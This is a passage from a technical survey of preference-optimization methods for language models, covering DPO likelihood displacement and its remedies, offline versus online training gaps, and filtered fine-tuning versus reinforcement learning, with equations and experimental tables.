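where $W_z$ is the row of the token matrix for word $z$. The first term measures how similar the chosen and rejected words are. The second is large when other likely words lie in the direction from the rejected word to the chosen one, and those words gain the most.

They tested this with statements that a model had to accept or reject in one word. After one pass of SFT on the chosen words, they ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

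| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Another form of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | Other spellings of "yes" |
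| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The largest fall, from 99% to 3%, was harmless because the model still answered yes, with different capitals or spacing. In the harmful cases, the chosen and rejected words had similar meanings. Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, the number of training examples, long responses or the SFT stage. None of these is necessary, since displacement occurred with one prompt and one-word answers, and in models that had skipped SFT.

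### Training a model to refuse

For longer responses, the hidden representations at every token also matter. Razin and colleagues summarize their effect in the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden representations over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. It has the same form as the condition on the gradients, but it takes only one forward pass per pair to compute.

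To test the score, they took five subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and ran DPO on each one separately. The higher the subset's scores, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell. In the lowest-scoring subset, that probability rose. Two other measures, the number of edits that separate the responses and the similarity of their final representations, didn't predict displacement.

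In the most serious failure, training meant to make models safer made them refuse fewer unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues started from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most such requests. Each model wrote two responses to each unsafe prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. The researchers ranked refusals above non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. After DPO on these pairs, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

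For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most of the labels only ranked one refusal above another and gave no reason to comply. A policy could satisfy all of these labels and still refuse every time, but gradient training didn't produce such a policy. Breaking ties between refusals at random made little difference, so how the reward model ranked refusals doesn't explain the result.

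Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding an SFT loss on the chosen responses also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less. Filtering worked when up to 15% of the pairs were kept, but keeping more made the refusal rate drop again. A developer would have to discard most of the dataset, although the model probably had little to learn from pairs of two refusals.

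The experiment does not include an RLHF run. An RL stage would at least have sampled the harmful responses as they became more common, and a reward model that had learned to score refusals higher would have given the harmful ones low scores.

### Remedies and rival explanations

DPO-Positive, or DPOP, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, was an early remedy. As *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) describes, it adds a term to the DPO loss. The new term penalizes the policy when a chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference policy:

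$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)-\beta\lambda\max\big(0,\,-\log\rho(y_w)\big)\Big)$$

where ρ is again the probability ratio. In the last row of the "No" and "Never" example, λ = 5 would raise the loss from 0.13 to 7.2, so training would turn back long before that point.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) instead multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor between 0 and 1, which weakens the downward push. In the example, a factor of 0.5 reduces the initial push on the hidden representation from 1 to 0.45, and the push reaches zero when "No" has fallen to about 47%. But the normalizing constant $Z$ drops out of DPO's derivation only if both rewards have the same weight, so this remedy loses the link to RLHF's optimum. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* takes a third approach, keeping the difficult pairs and ordering the training data by difficulty. With Llama-3-8B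 on UltraFeedback, it reports better results than DPOP or an added SFT loss.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the fall in both log-probabilities to a "squeezing effect" that occurs when training pushes a response's probability down. Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the last. A gradient step raises the other two logits in proportion to their current probabilities, so the first logit rises far more. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are about 96%, 4% and 0.2%. The middle token has lost more than half its probability, although it was not labeled as bad. A chosen response that contains that token in a similar context also becomes less likely. This fits a result in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), where a third response that was already likely after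 SFT gained probability during DPO.

Other explanations focus more on the objective than on the path. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) points to the lack of normalization in the implicit reward, which leaves DPO unable to account fully for unseen responses. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) examines penalties of the form $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})]$ and proves that resisting displacement requires $f$ to have its minimum at 1 or above. The KL divergence doesn't meet this condition because it uses $f(t)=t\log t$, which has its minimum at about 0.37. SquaredPO, a method designed to meet the condition, clearly reduced displacement in experiments and was competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks. The condition is necessary but not known to be sufficient, and the proof covers only optimal solutions,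 so it doesn't rule out the explanations based on training steps.

### When both probabilities should fall

Some fall in probability is unavoidable. If chosen responses have the same distribution as samples from the reference policy, the average change in their log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

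which is negative as soon as the policy changes at all. Song and colleagues object to an earlier explanation of displacement that relied on this assumption. In practice, they say, the reference policy more naturally generates both responses in a pair. But then the same formula applies to the chosen and rejected responses taken together. Their combined average must fall, although the chosen ones alone may still rise.

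Song and colleagues argue that it can be desirable for the chosen and rejected responses to both become less likely. If every response in the data is mediocre, a policy can only improve by making those responses less likely. In the earlier simulation with shared features, the chosen responses lost probability while the best response, which was missing from the data, gained it. This happened under both online RL and DPO, so displacement alone is not a sign that DPO has departed from RLHF. Displacement is harder to defend when responses share no features, because the probability can then go to unseen responses of any quality.

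*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) analyzes a single DPO step and reaches a related conclusion. The step raises a response's probability if the response wins comparisons more often than the current policy's implicit reward predicts. A weak response that happened to beat a worse one may therefore be marked as chosen even though its probability should fall. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the effects of raising and lowering response probabilities, and suggests that lowering them may help DPO generalize better than SFT.

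Whether displacement does harm seems to depend on how many good responses a prompt has. An open-ended chat prompt has many, so probability that leaves one can easily move to another, and Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is often benign in general instruction following. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that only a few responses to mathematics and reasoning problems are correct, and cites several studies in which DPO reduced performance on them. The log-probability of the chosen responses doesn't show whether the lost probability moved to good responses or bad ones, so a developer has to sample from the trained policy to find out.

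### Making online DPO follow the RLHF gradient

In online DPO, the developer decides how to sample the pairs, and the right choice can bring DPO's path close to RLHF's. Let $\Delta r$ be the true reward gap between two responses and $\Delta s$ the gap between their implicit rewards. If the preference probabilities are exact, both gradients average the same vector, $\nabla\log\pi(y)-\nabla\log\pi(y')$, over pairs of responses. They multiply it by different amounts:

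$$\text{RLHF: }\;\Delta r-\Delta s,\qquad\text{DPO: }\;\sigma(\Delta r)-\sigma(\Delta s)\approx\sigma'(\Delta s)\,(\Delta r-\Delta s)$$

The slope of the sigmoid, $\sigma'$, is 0.25 at zero and shrinks as the gap $\Delta s$ grows, so DPO gives too little weight to pairs that the policy already separates widely. Sampling pairs in proportion to $1/\sigma'(\Delta s)$ cancels this effect.

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a sampling method. Since $1/\sigma'(\Delta s)=2+e^{\Delta s}+e^{-\Delta s}$, a mixture of two kinds of pair gives the right proportions. In some pairs, both responses come from the current policy. In the others, one response comes from a distribution proportional to $\pi^{1+\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-\beta}$, which exaggerates what the policy has learned so far, and the other comes from one proportional to $\pi^{1-\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}$,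 which partly undoes it. With these pairs and a suitable weight for each prompt, the DPO gradient matches the RLHF gradient up to a positive factor and a second-order error.

They also trained Llama-3.1-8B with a simplified version, using a reward model in place of human annotators. This version earned more reward than the other sampling methods they tried and stayed closer to the reference policy. When they collected new pairs after each pass through the data, it cut annotation and computing costs by more than 40%.

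Shi and colleagues prove a similar theorem about the objectives and put a limit on the error. With the sampling distribution held fixed at each step, the online DPO loss has the same gradient as

$$\frac{2\beta}{c}\left(-J(\pi)+\frac{1}{4\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\,(\Delta r-\Delta s)^2\big]\right),\qquad|\varepsilon|\le\frac{\delta}{6\sqrt3\;\sigma'(R_{\max}+\delta)}$$

where $J$ is the RLHF objective with the true reward, $c$ acts as a step size for each prompt, rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and δ is the largest error in the implicit reward gaps. The limit on ε rises steeply with the scale of the rewards because $\sigma'$ is nearly zero for large gaps. At the start of training, when $\Delta s=0$, DPO's multiplier is 99% of the linear approximation for a true gap of 0.4, 92% for a gap of 1, and only 48% for a gap of 4.

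To test this, Shi and colleagues multiplied the true reward by 0.4, 1 and 4 and trained GPT-2-large with online DPO and with RLHF. RLHF gained a clear advantage as the scale increased, as the theorem predicts. Their RLHF runs minimized $(\Delta r-\Delta s)^2$ on sampled pairs, so the two methods differed mainly in whether the reward gaps passed through a sigmoid. The experiment is therefore a fairly clean test of the theorem, but not of PPO.

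The online DPO runs sampled both responses from the current policy instead of using PILAF, on the grounds that the two samplers are very similar at β = 0.1. This approximation is less accurate when rewards are large. Relative to pairs with no implicit reward gap, pairs with a gap of 4 are about 14 times as common under PILAF as under plain sampling. Some of RLHF's advantage at the largest scale may therefore come from DPO's sampler. If the policy class is too small, even PILAF can't guarantee that DPO reaches RLHF's result.

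### Stopping time, learning rate and β

In the "No" and "Never" example, a developer who stops after the first step gets a model that answers "No" 51% of the time. One more step reduces that to 13%. The stopping time, the learning rate and β all help determine where along such a path training ends, but β also changes the optimum.

Loss does not reliably show when to stop training. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), DPO's validation loss was lowest after one pass through the data, but the policy's reward was slightly higher after half a pass. The paper suggests that DPO's link between learning a reward and learning a policy may hold only when the optimization error is zero. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimization in DPO, IPO and a third offline method, in models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. According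 to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), quality can start to fall before the first pass is complete.

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of learning rate and β. The study trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the same data, with a grid of settings for each. At 4 billion parameters, the best setting beat the worst by about 295 Elo points, equivalent to winning 84.5% of comparisons. The best setting beat the SFT model by only 176 points, or 73.3% of comparisons, and the worst settings left the model worse than before DPO.

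Choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss worked badly. On a scale where 0 is the best setting in the grid and 1 the worst, this choice averaged 0.62 on chat benchmarks and was the worst setting for the smallest model. Losses at different values of β aren't comparable, which is part of the problem. But even among runs with the same β, which share an objective, the rank correlation between low loss and overall benchmark performance ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes.

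Good settings also didn't transfer well to another dataset. The table's second column gives results, on the same 0-to-1 scale, for settings that Mahadik and colleagues chose on their main dataset, Dolci, and then applied to UltraFeedback. The third column gives the rank correlation between overall scores about 30% of the way through training on Dolci and at the end.

| Model size | Dolci settings on UltraFeedback | Early and final rankings |
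|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| 1.7B | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 4B | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 8B | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 14B | 1.00 | 0.63 |

For the two largest models, the best setting on one dataset was the worst of the nine on the other. Short trial runs on the target model and data were a better guide. Mahadik and colleagues ran each setting with only one random seed, so some differences between neighbouring settings may be noise, though a gap of 295 Elo points is probably too large to be noise.

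Sensitivity also depends on the task. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a small model to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases, and found that results differed only modestly across learning rates and values of β. Each preference pair consisted of the correct label and the incorrect one. After SFT the model presumably gave almost all its probability to those two labels, which left little room for displacement to a third output.

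## Offline and online training: the measured gap and its explanations

Online training usually produces a better model than offline training, even when both use the same preference data. The equivalence theorems do not predict this gap. In 2024 and 2025, researchers measured it under controlled conditions and tested about ten explanations.

### The gap at equal distance from the reference policy

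In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the IPO loss for both offline and online training. The offline runs used response pairs from a fixed dataset. The online runs sampled both responses from the current policy, and a preference model (a network that predicts which of two responses people prefer) picked the better one.

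The experiments used four public datasets: summaries of Reddit posts, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and user comparisons from Chatbot Arena. For each dataset, a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters was trained on the original pairs and then used to relabel them. This model replaced human annotators as a known standard of quality, and was also used to evaluate the finished policies. Online runs had no direct access to it. They used a separate preference model with 770 million parameters, the same size as the policies, trained on the same relabelled pairs as the offline policies.

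A policy that moves further from the reference policy can improve more but can also over-optimize more, so Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence. In both kinds of training, the win rate rose with the divergence and then fell. At a given divergence, the online policies generally won more often, and their best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The lead was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two datasets. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, so tuning is unlikely to explain the online advantage.

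### Coverage, data quality, loss and model size

Coverage is an obvious possible explanation for the gap, because an online run produces far more varied responses than a fixed dataset contains. Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained offline policies on the fully shuffled pairs. On most datasets these policies did little better than those trained on the original fixed data, though on Chatbot Arena they came close to the online result. Training on the same pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences between machines, and light shuffling did no harm. An exact optimizer would reach the same policy whatever the order, so the result suggests that the gap depends more on the path of training than on what the data contain.

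Poor responses in the original dataset do not seem to explain the gap. Tang and colleagues tested this by having the final online policy write both responses in every pair and the golden model label them. Offline policies trained on these pairs improved only slightly on the SFT model and stayed far below the online policy that wrote the responses. Training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model. A policy apparently learns little from good responses that it would almost never produce itself.

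When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with plain SFT on the better response of each pair, online training still did better than offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where offline training was as good or slightly better. But with this loss, training on shuffled online data matched the online run. Coverage therefore seems to explain the gap better for SFT on the better responses than for losses that also lower the probability of rejected responses.

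They also trained policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters. The gap between online training and ordinary offline training narrowed slowly as model size increased, and it is unclear whether it would ever close. Offline policies trained on shuffled online data caught up faster in two of the three tasks tested.

### Better at ranking, worse at writing

Tang and colleagues used the policies' implicit rewards to classify the pairs in the dataset. Offline policies were right 60% to 70% of the time. Online policies were right slightly less than half the time, yet they wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, higher accuracy did not go with a higher win rate.

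An offline policy trains on the same pairs throughout and can keep getting better at distinguishing the two responses in each pair. An online policy trains on its own responses, which change as it improves. It learns to shift probability among the responses it currently gives, which is closer to what its users want.

Training lowered the probability of the dataset's chosen responses in every kind of run, most of all in the offline runs. Tang and colleagues suggest that offline training often reaches its accuracy through this kind of likelihood displacement.

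The separate preference model ranked responses from the online run more accurately than either kind of policy did. Its accuracy fell as the online policy moved away from the original data, which helps explain the over-optimization. It may have been more accurate partly because it reads both responses together, whereas an implicit reward scores them one at a time. No policy was significantly better than chance at ranking its own samples. Since an optimal policy could rank them, Tang and colleagues conclude that all their policies were probably far from optimal.

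### A comparison with the same data and the same loss

Swamy and colleagues compared offline and online DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The explicit reward model and the offline policy started from the same SFT checkpoint and learned from the same human preference pairs. For online DPO, the starting policy wrote 25 responses to each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. All the DPO runs used the same loss and settings. GPT-4o compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

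| Training | Win rate, 1.4B | Win rate, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With the same starting point and number of gradient steps, online DPO's win rate was about 6 points higher at both sizes. In another version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues report a gap of 10 to 12 points, which stayed roughly constant when they trained on smaller shares of the data. The lower figure is safer for the full dataset because it comes directly from the matched runs in the table. Each win rate is based on 600 prompts, so its sampling error is about 2 points, and a 6-point gap at both sizes is probably real.

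The online runs were less online than those of Tang and colleagues. To save computation, Swamy and colleagues sampled the responses only once, from the starting policy. Their experiment therefore measures the effect of replacing human-labelled pairs written by a variety of other models with pairs written by the starting policy and labelled by a reward model. It doesn't measure the value of sampling throughout training. The new pairs also have a sharper contrast, because they consist of the best and worst of 25 responses.

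### Five explanations and their tests

Tang and colleagues concluded that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues respond with the data processing inequality rather than an experiment. The inequality doesn't show that the samples are useless to a training run with limited computation, and the shuffling experiment suggests that such a run can depend heavily on the order of its data.

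Another possible explanation is that offline DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference policy, as the coverage theorems predict. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes but doubt that it explains the whole gap. Adding a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO doesn't fully close the gap with online methods. SimPO, an offline method with no reference policy, does well on several benchmarks. Online training also does better on some tasks where staying close to the reference policy has little value. They also point out that all their own runs used the same regularizer, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the coverage argument is that the same DPO loss controls the policy only on the responses in the data, and those responses differed between the offline and online runs.

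Online training might also present an easier optimization problem. Since both arms used the same loss, Swamy and colleagues consider whether extra samples could reduce the computation needed to find a solution even if they add no information. They compare this to filling in more squares of a Sudoku that already has only one solution. To test it, they added about 117,000 prompts from the SFT dataset to the 93,000 in the preference data, and used the policy and reward model to produce pairs for them too. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. The extra samples hardly helped, but the original 93,000 pairs may already have provided most of the computational benefit.

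The offline run also appears not to have found the best available policy. Swamy and colleagues scored policies without GPT-4o, by how well they explained the human labels, minus the KL penalty. A round of online DPO improved on the offline policy by this measure as well, so the gap isn't just a result of GPT-4o overrating the summaries from online training.

The next explanation is that explicit reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. The human preference pairs came from many models, so Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset in which the SFT model wrote both responses and GPT-4o chose the winner. With this dataset, offline DPO reached 56.8%, online DPO from the SFT model reached 58.8%, and online DPO after offline DPO reached 65.2%. They take the last figure as evidence against the explanation, because online training still helped when the data were narrow.

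With the same starting point, the online lead shrank from 6.4 points to 2, which is within the sampling error. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, since online DPO from the SFT model then only relabels the same kind of responses. But it suggests that much of the original gap came from the source of the offline pairs. Offline DPO improved by about 7 points once these pairs came from the SFT model, though some of that improvement may be due to the labels, which came from the same model that judged the results.

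The remaining explanation is that explicit reward models generalize better. Swamy and colleagues measured the probability that each kind of model assigned to human labels on held-out pairs. A model with no preference between the responses would score 0.5.

| Reward model | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward, trained with DPO | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Sum of the policy's log-probabilities, no reference policy | 0.567 | 0.598 |
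| Explicit reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |

The same order appeared in a best-of-N test, in which a policy generates N responses and the reward model selects one. When N was large enough, the explicit models selected the best summaries and the DPO models selected the worst.

Most of the difference in the table comes from the reference policy, especially at the larger size, where removing it closes 0.053 of the 0.065 gap. However, the runs used different values of β, which sets the scale of the scores. Two models can rank every pair identically and still assign different probabilities to the labels, so the best-of-N test is better evidence. Swamy and colleagues don't reject this explanation, but they object that it leaves open why two models with the same starting checkpoint and data should generalize differently.

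### Simple rewards and complicated policies

Their own explanation depends on the generation-verification gap. For example, a good summary may be easier to recognize than to write. The argument has three premises.

The first premise is that the true reward is a simpler function than the policy that is optimal for it. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. A reward model only has to represent the rule that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, which a few examples are enough to show, whereas a policy has to specify the best direction in every cell. The same difficulty arises for a language model, because it has to learn the soft value function. Computing a policy's implicit reward takes only a logarithm, but finding the optimal policy for a reward requires planning or RL.

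As evidence that summarization fits this description, they varied the size of the reward model in the best-of-N test. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters selected summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy about as well as one the same size as the policy. Larger reward models didn't help a small policy either, but a larger policy did write better summaries. This supports the view that a small network can represent the reward. It is weaker evidence about the policy, because large models already write better summaries before preference training. The relevant comparison would be between the complexity of the reward and the complexity of the change that preference training has to make to the policy.

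The second premise is that networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. Without this premise, the explanation would contradict the equivalence theorem, in which the reward model and the policy come from equally large classes and should need equal amounts of data. Swamy and colleagues cite a large literature on neural networks' bias toward simple functions, but they don't test the premise for reward models. Shi and colleagues' theorem about sparse rewards is a formal example of the same idea, although it requires an estimation method designed to look for sparsity.

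The third premise is that RL restricts the final choice to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Suppose there are a thousand simple reward functions, each with one optimal policy, and the network can represent $10^{18}$ policies. RLHF then chooses among at most a thousand policies. If every comparison could rule out half the remaining candidates, RLHF would need about 10 comparisons, and a direct search through all the policies would need about 60. The reward model rules out policies that only a complicated reward could justify, which helps if the true reward is simple, but it adds no information about people's preferences.

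Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF with a simple reward model gives the same result as maximum likelihood over only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, provided the policy class contains all of them. Offline training could therefore do equally well if developers could restrict it to those policies. The only known way to do so seems to be fitting a reward model first and then optimizing a policy against it.

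### Two tasks where the gap nearly vanished

If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when writing a good response is no harder than recognizing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways with the 1.4-billion-parameter model, each time measuring how much a round of online DPO improved an offline DPO policy. For ordinary summaries, the improvement had been 9.6 points.

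One test shortened the summaries to two words, so that the policy had very little planning to do. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs, labelled them and judged the results. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons and online DPO 23.2%. With 6,000 test prompts, the difference of 1.3 points is barely distinguishable from noise.

In the other test, they made the reward more complicated by labelling pairs with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary written by a person. Neither the policy nor the reward model had access to the reference. To predict the score exactly, a reward model would need the reference's wording, and a model that had the wording could write it out as its own summary. Online DPO scored 0.352, compared with 0.354 for the offline policy it started from and 0.358 for a second pass of offline DPO.

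Both results fit the prediction, but other explanations predict them too. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than ordinary ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better and fresh samples add less. With ROUGE-L, a reward model that isn't given the reference summary will probably rank responses badly, and online training against a bad reward model shouldn't help under any of the explanations. A more decisive test would hold response length and reward model accuracy fixed and change only how hard it is to plan a good response.

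The experiment with smaller datasets is also a limited test of the explanation. Under the explanation, the gap should disappear with unlimited data, since enough comparisons would determine the policy directly. Instead, the gap stayed about the same as the dataset grew. Swamy and colleagues reply that reward models may learn more complicated functions as data accumulate, each still simpler than its optimal policy, and that the full dataset may be far too small for the gap to close. That is possible, but then almost any pattern over this range of data would have been compatible with the explanation.

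### Which part the verification result affects

Swamy and colleagues also use the generation-verification gap to explain why implicit rewards did worse on held-out pairs. Razin and colleagues' proof and Hamiltonian-cycle test undermine this part of the argument by showing that an implicit reward can rank answers correctly even when its policy can't produce correct ones.

A simple example shows how a policy can do this without planning. Suppose the reference policy proposes routes through a network and stops after a complete route 99% of the time. The trained policy chooses the steps of the route just as the reference policy does. It also stops 99% of the time after a valid route, but after an invalid route it stops only 50% of the time and otherwise adds text that never appears in the data. At β = 1, valid routes have an implicit reward of 0 and invalid ones −0.68. The trained policy therefore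 ranks every pair correctly, but it finds valid routes as rarely as it did before training.

Like an explicit reward model, this policy only has to recognize a finished route. Recognition is enough because the labels contain no information about the extra text. Needing to generate responses is therefore not a good explanation for the poor ranking accuracy of implicit rewards.

The argument about the quality of trained policies still holds, because the policy in the example fits every label without giving any more good responses. RL with an accurate explicit reward model would instead reward the policy for finding valid routes, provided it sampled some. Direct training on labels can improve how well a policy ranks responses without improving the responses it writes, which helps explain why skill at ranking did not match skill at writing in the policies that Tang and colleagues trained.

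### Where the best responses lie

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that fresh samples matter most when the reference policy seldom gives the best responses. They designed three tasks in which the true reward depends only on response length, and trained policies with PPO against a reward model learned from preference pairs. Each update used 64 responses, but the number the policy generated at a time varied between runs. When it generated 64, every update used fresh responses, but when it generated 256, the last of four updates used responses from a policy three updates old.

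- When shorter was always better, the best responses were rare under the reference policy, and fresher samples led to shorter responses and faster learning.
- When the best length was the average length in the data, the reference policy already gave many good responses, and freshness made little difference.
- When shorter was better and 95% of the responses in the preference data had been cut short, so that the data no longer resembled the reference policy's output, fresh samples had an even larger advantage.

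Suppose a policy usually writes 200 words and rarely fewer than 100. Training with a reward model can shift it towards 100-word responses. Once it regularly writes 100 words, it will sometimes write 50, and training can then reinforce those shorter responses. If all the samples come from the original policy, training has few 50-word responses to reinforce.

Tajwar and colleagues found similar results for two other online methods, and in a more realistic test with a Pythia model and general instructions. They also compared online and offline DPO on the length tasks. Online DPO learned faster and reached a better result than offline DPO or PPO in the two tasks where the best responses were rare, while all the methods did about equally well in the third. They attribute online DPO's advantage both to sampling, which supplies responses near the current policy, and to DPO's downward push on rejected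 responses, which quickly moves probability among responses.

The simplicity of rewards alone does not easily explain these results. Length is an equally simple reward in all three tasks, and within each task every PPO run trained against a learned reward model. Limiting training to policies that are optimal for simple rewards would affect runs with fresh and stale samples equally. Swamy and colleagues may therefore have identified one benefit of online training, using a separate reward model, while Tajwar and colleagues measured another, drawing new samples as the policy changes.

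Each sample can be used for more than one update. In the task where shorter was better, PPO performed about as well with eight updates on each sample as with one. An online form of filtered SFT improved with two updates per sample but got worse with many more. PPO probably handles reuse better because it limits the influence of responses that the current policy has become much more or much less likely to give.

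### How fresh the samples need to be

Some methods fall between fully offline and fully online training because they periodically regenerate their data. In iterative DPO, the policy trains on a whole dataset, generates a new one and starts again. Semi-online DPO does the same at shorter intervals. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues varied the interval in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems and on chat. An answer checker labelled the mathematics responses, and an existing reward model scored the chat responses. They also tested GRPO, an RL algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average.

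| Training | Updates between new samples | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 27.3% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | Never renewed | 53.7% | 53.2% | 39.4% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% | 61.1% |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7% | 58.5% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 75.2% | 59.1% |

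Renewing the samples every 100 updates was enough to match online DPO on mathematics. On chat, an interval of 10 updates came close to online DPO, while an interval of 100 was unstable with the settings used. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling of the data does no harm. However, with GPT-4o as the judge instead of an older GPT-4 model, semi-online training with an interval of 10 scored 43.0% on Arena-Hard, compared with 50.4% for online DPO, a difference well outside the confidence intervals.

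The offline runs here used responses from the starting policy, labelled by a reward model or an answer checker, so Swamy and colleagues would have called them online. The large gap between offline and online DPO in this table is therefore in addition to any gain from scoring the starting policy's responses. All the runs used the same source of rewards, so the gap must come from renewing the samples. But each new sample also brought a new label from outside the preference data, so the data processing inequality doesn't rule out a benefit from new samples.

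Online training had side effects. The chat reward model gave long answers higher scores, and responses grew longer as training went on. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore used a length-corrected score to choose among saved versions of the policy. On mathematics, the policy's next-token choices became much less varied during both online and semi-online training. Training on chat alone with online DPO reduced accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Likelihood displacement was less of a problem. In the online and semi-online mathematics runs, the log-probabilities of chosen responses didn't fall much, and adding an SFT loss on those responses brought no benefit.

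Semi-online training is attractive mainly because it is easier to run. Between renewals, many machines can generate and score responses in parallel without waiting for the latest weights. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) uses it for this reason in protein design. The policy generates a batch of protein sequences, several predictors score their properties, and the policy is then trained for several DPO steps before generating more.

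Lanchantin and colleagues tested only one language model, and the largest policies in Tang and colleagues' study had 11 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the size of the gap in much larger models. Swamy and colleagues predict a wider gap in multi-turn conversations and agent tasks because these require more planning, but their experiments cover only summarization. Fully online training is also slow on agent tasks because a single attempt can take a long time. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest semi-online training for these tasks because the policy can keep updating while long attempts are still running.

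## Fine-tuning on filtered samples and reinforcement learning

Filtered SFT and RL are easiest to compare when a checker passes or fails each response, as with mathematics problems that have known answers. A policy's expected reward is then its success rate, the chance that a response sampled from it passes. RL raises this rate directly. Filtered SFT makes the samples that passed more likely, which maximizes a lower bound on the rate. The two methods share an optimum, and their gradients are closely related when the samples come from the current policy.

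### A lower bound on the success rate

Consider a single prompt. Let $R(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ passes and 0 if it fails, let $S(\pi)$ be the policy's success rate, and let $p$ be the success rate of the reference policy. The samples come from the reference policy, so it helps to rewrite the success rate as an average over that policy's responses:

$$S(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\rho(y)\,R(y)],\qquad\rho(y)=\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

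This step is exact if the reference policy can produce every response that the new policy can. Qin and Springenberg then apply the inequality $u\ge1+\log u$, which is an equality only at $u=1$:

$$S(\pi)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[R(y)\,(1+\log\rho(y))\big]\;=\;p\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi(y)\,\big|\,\text{pass}\big]+\text{constant}$$

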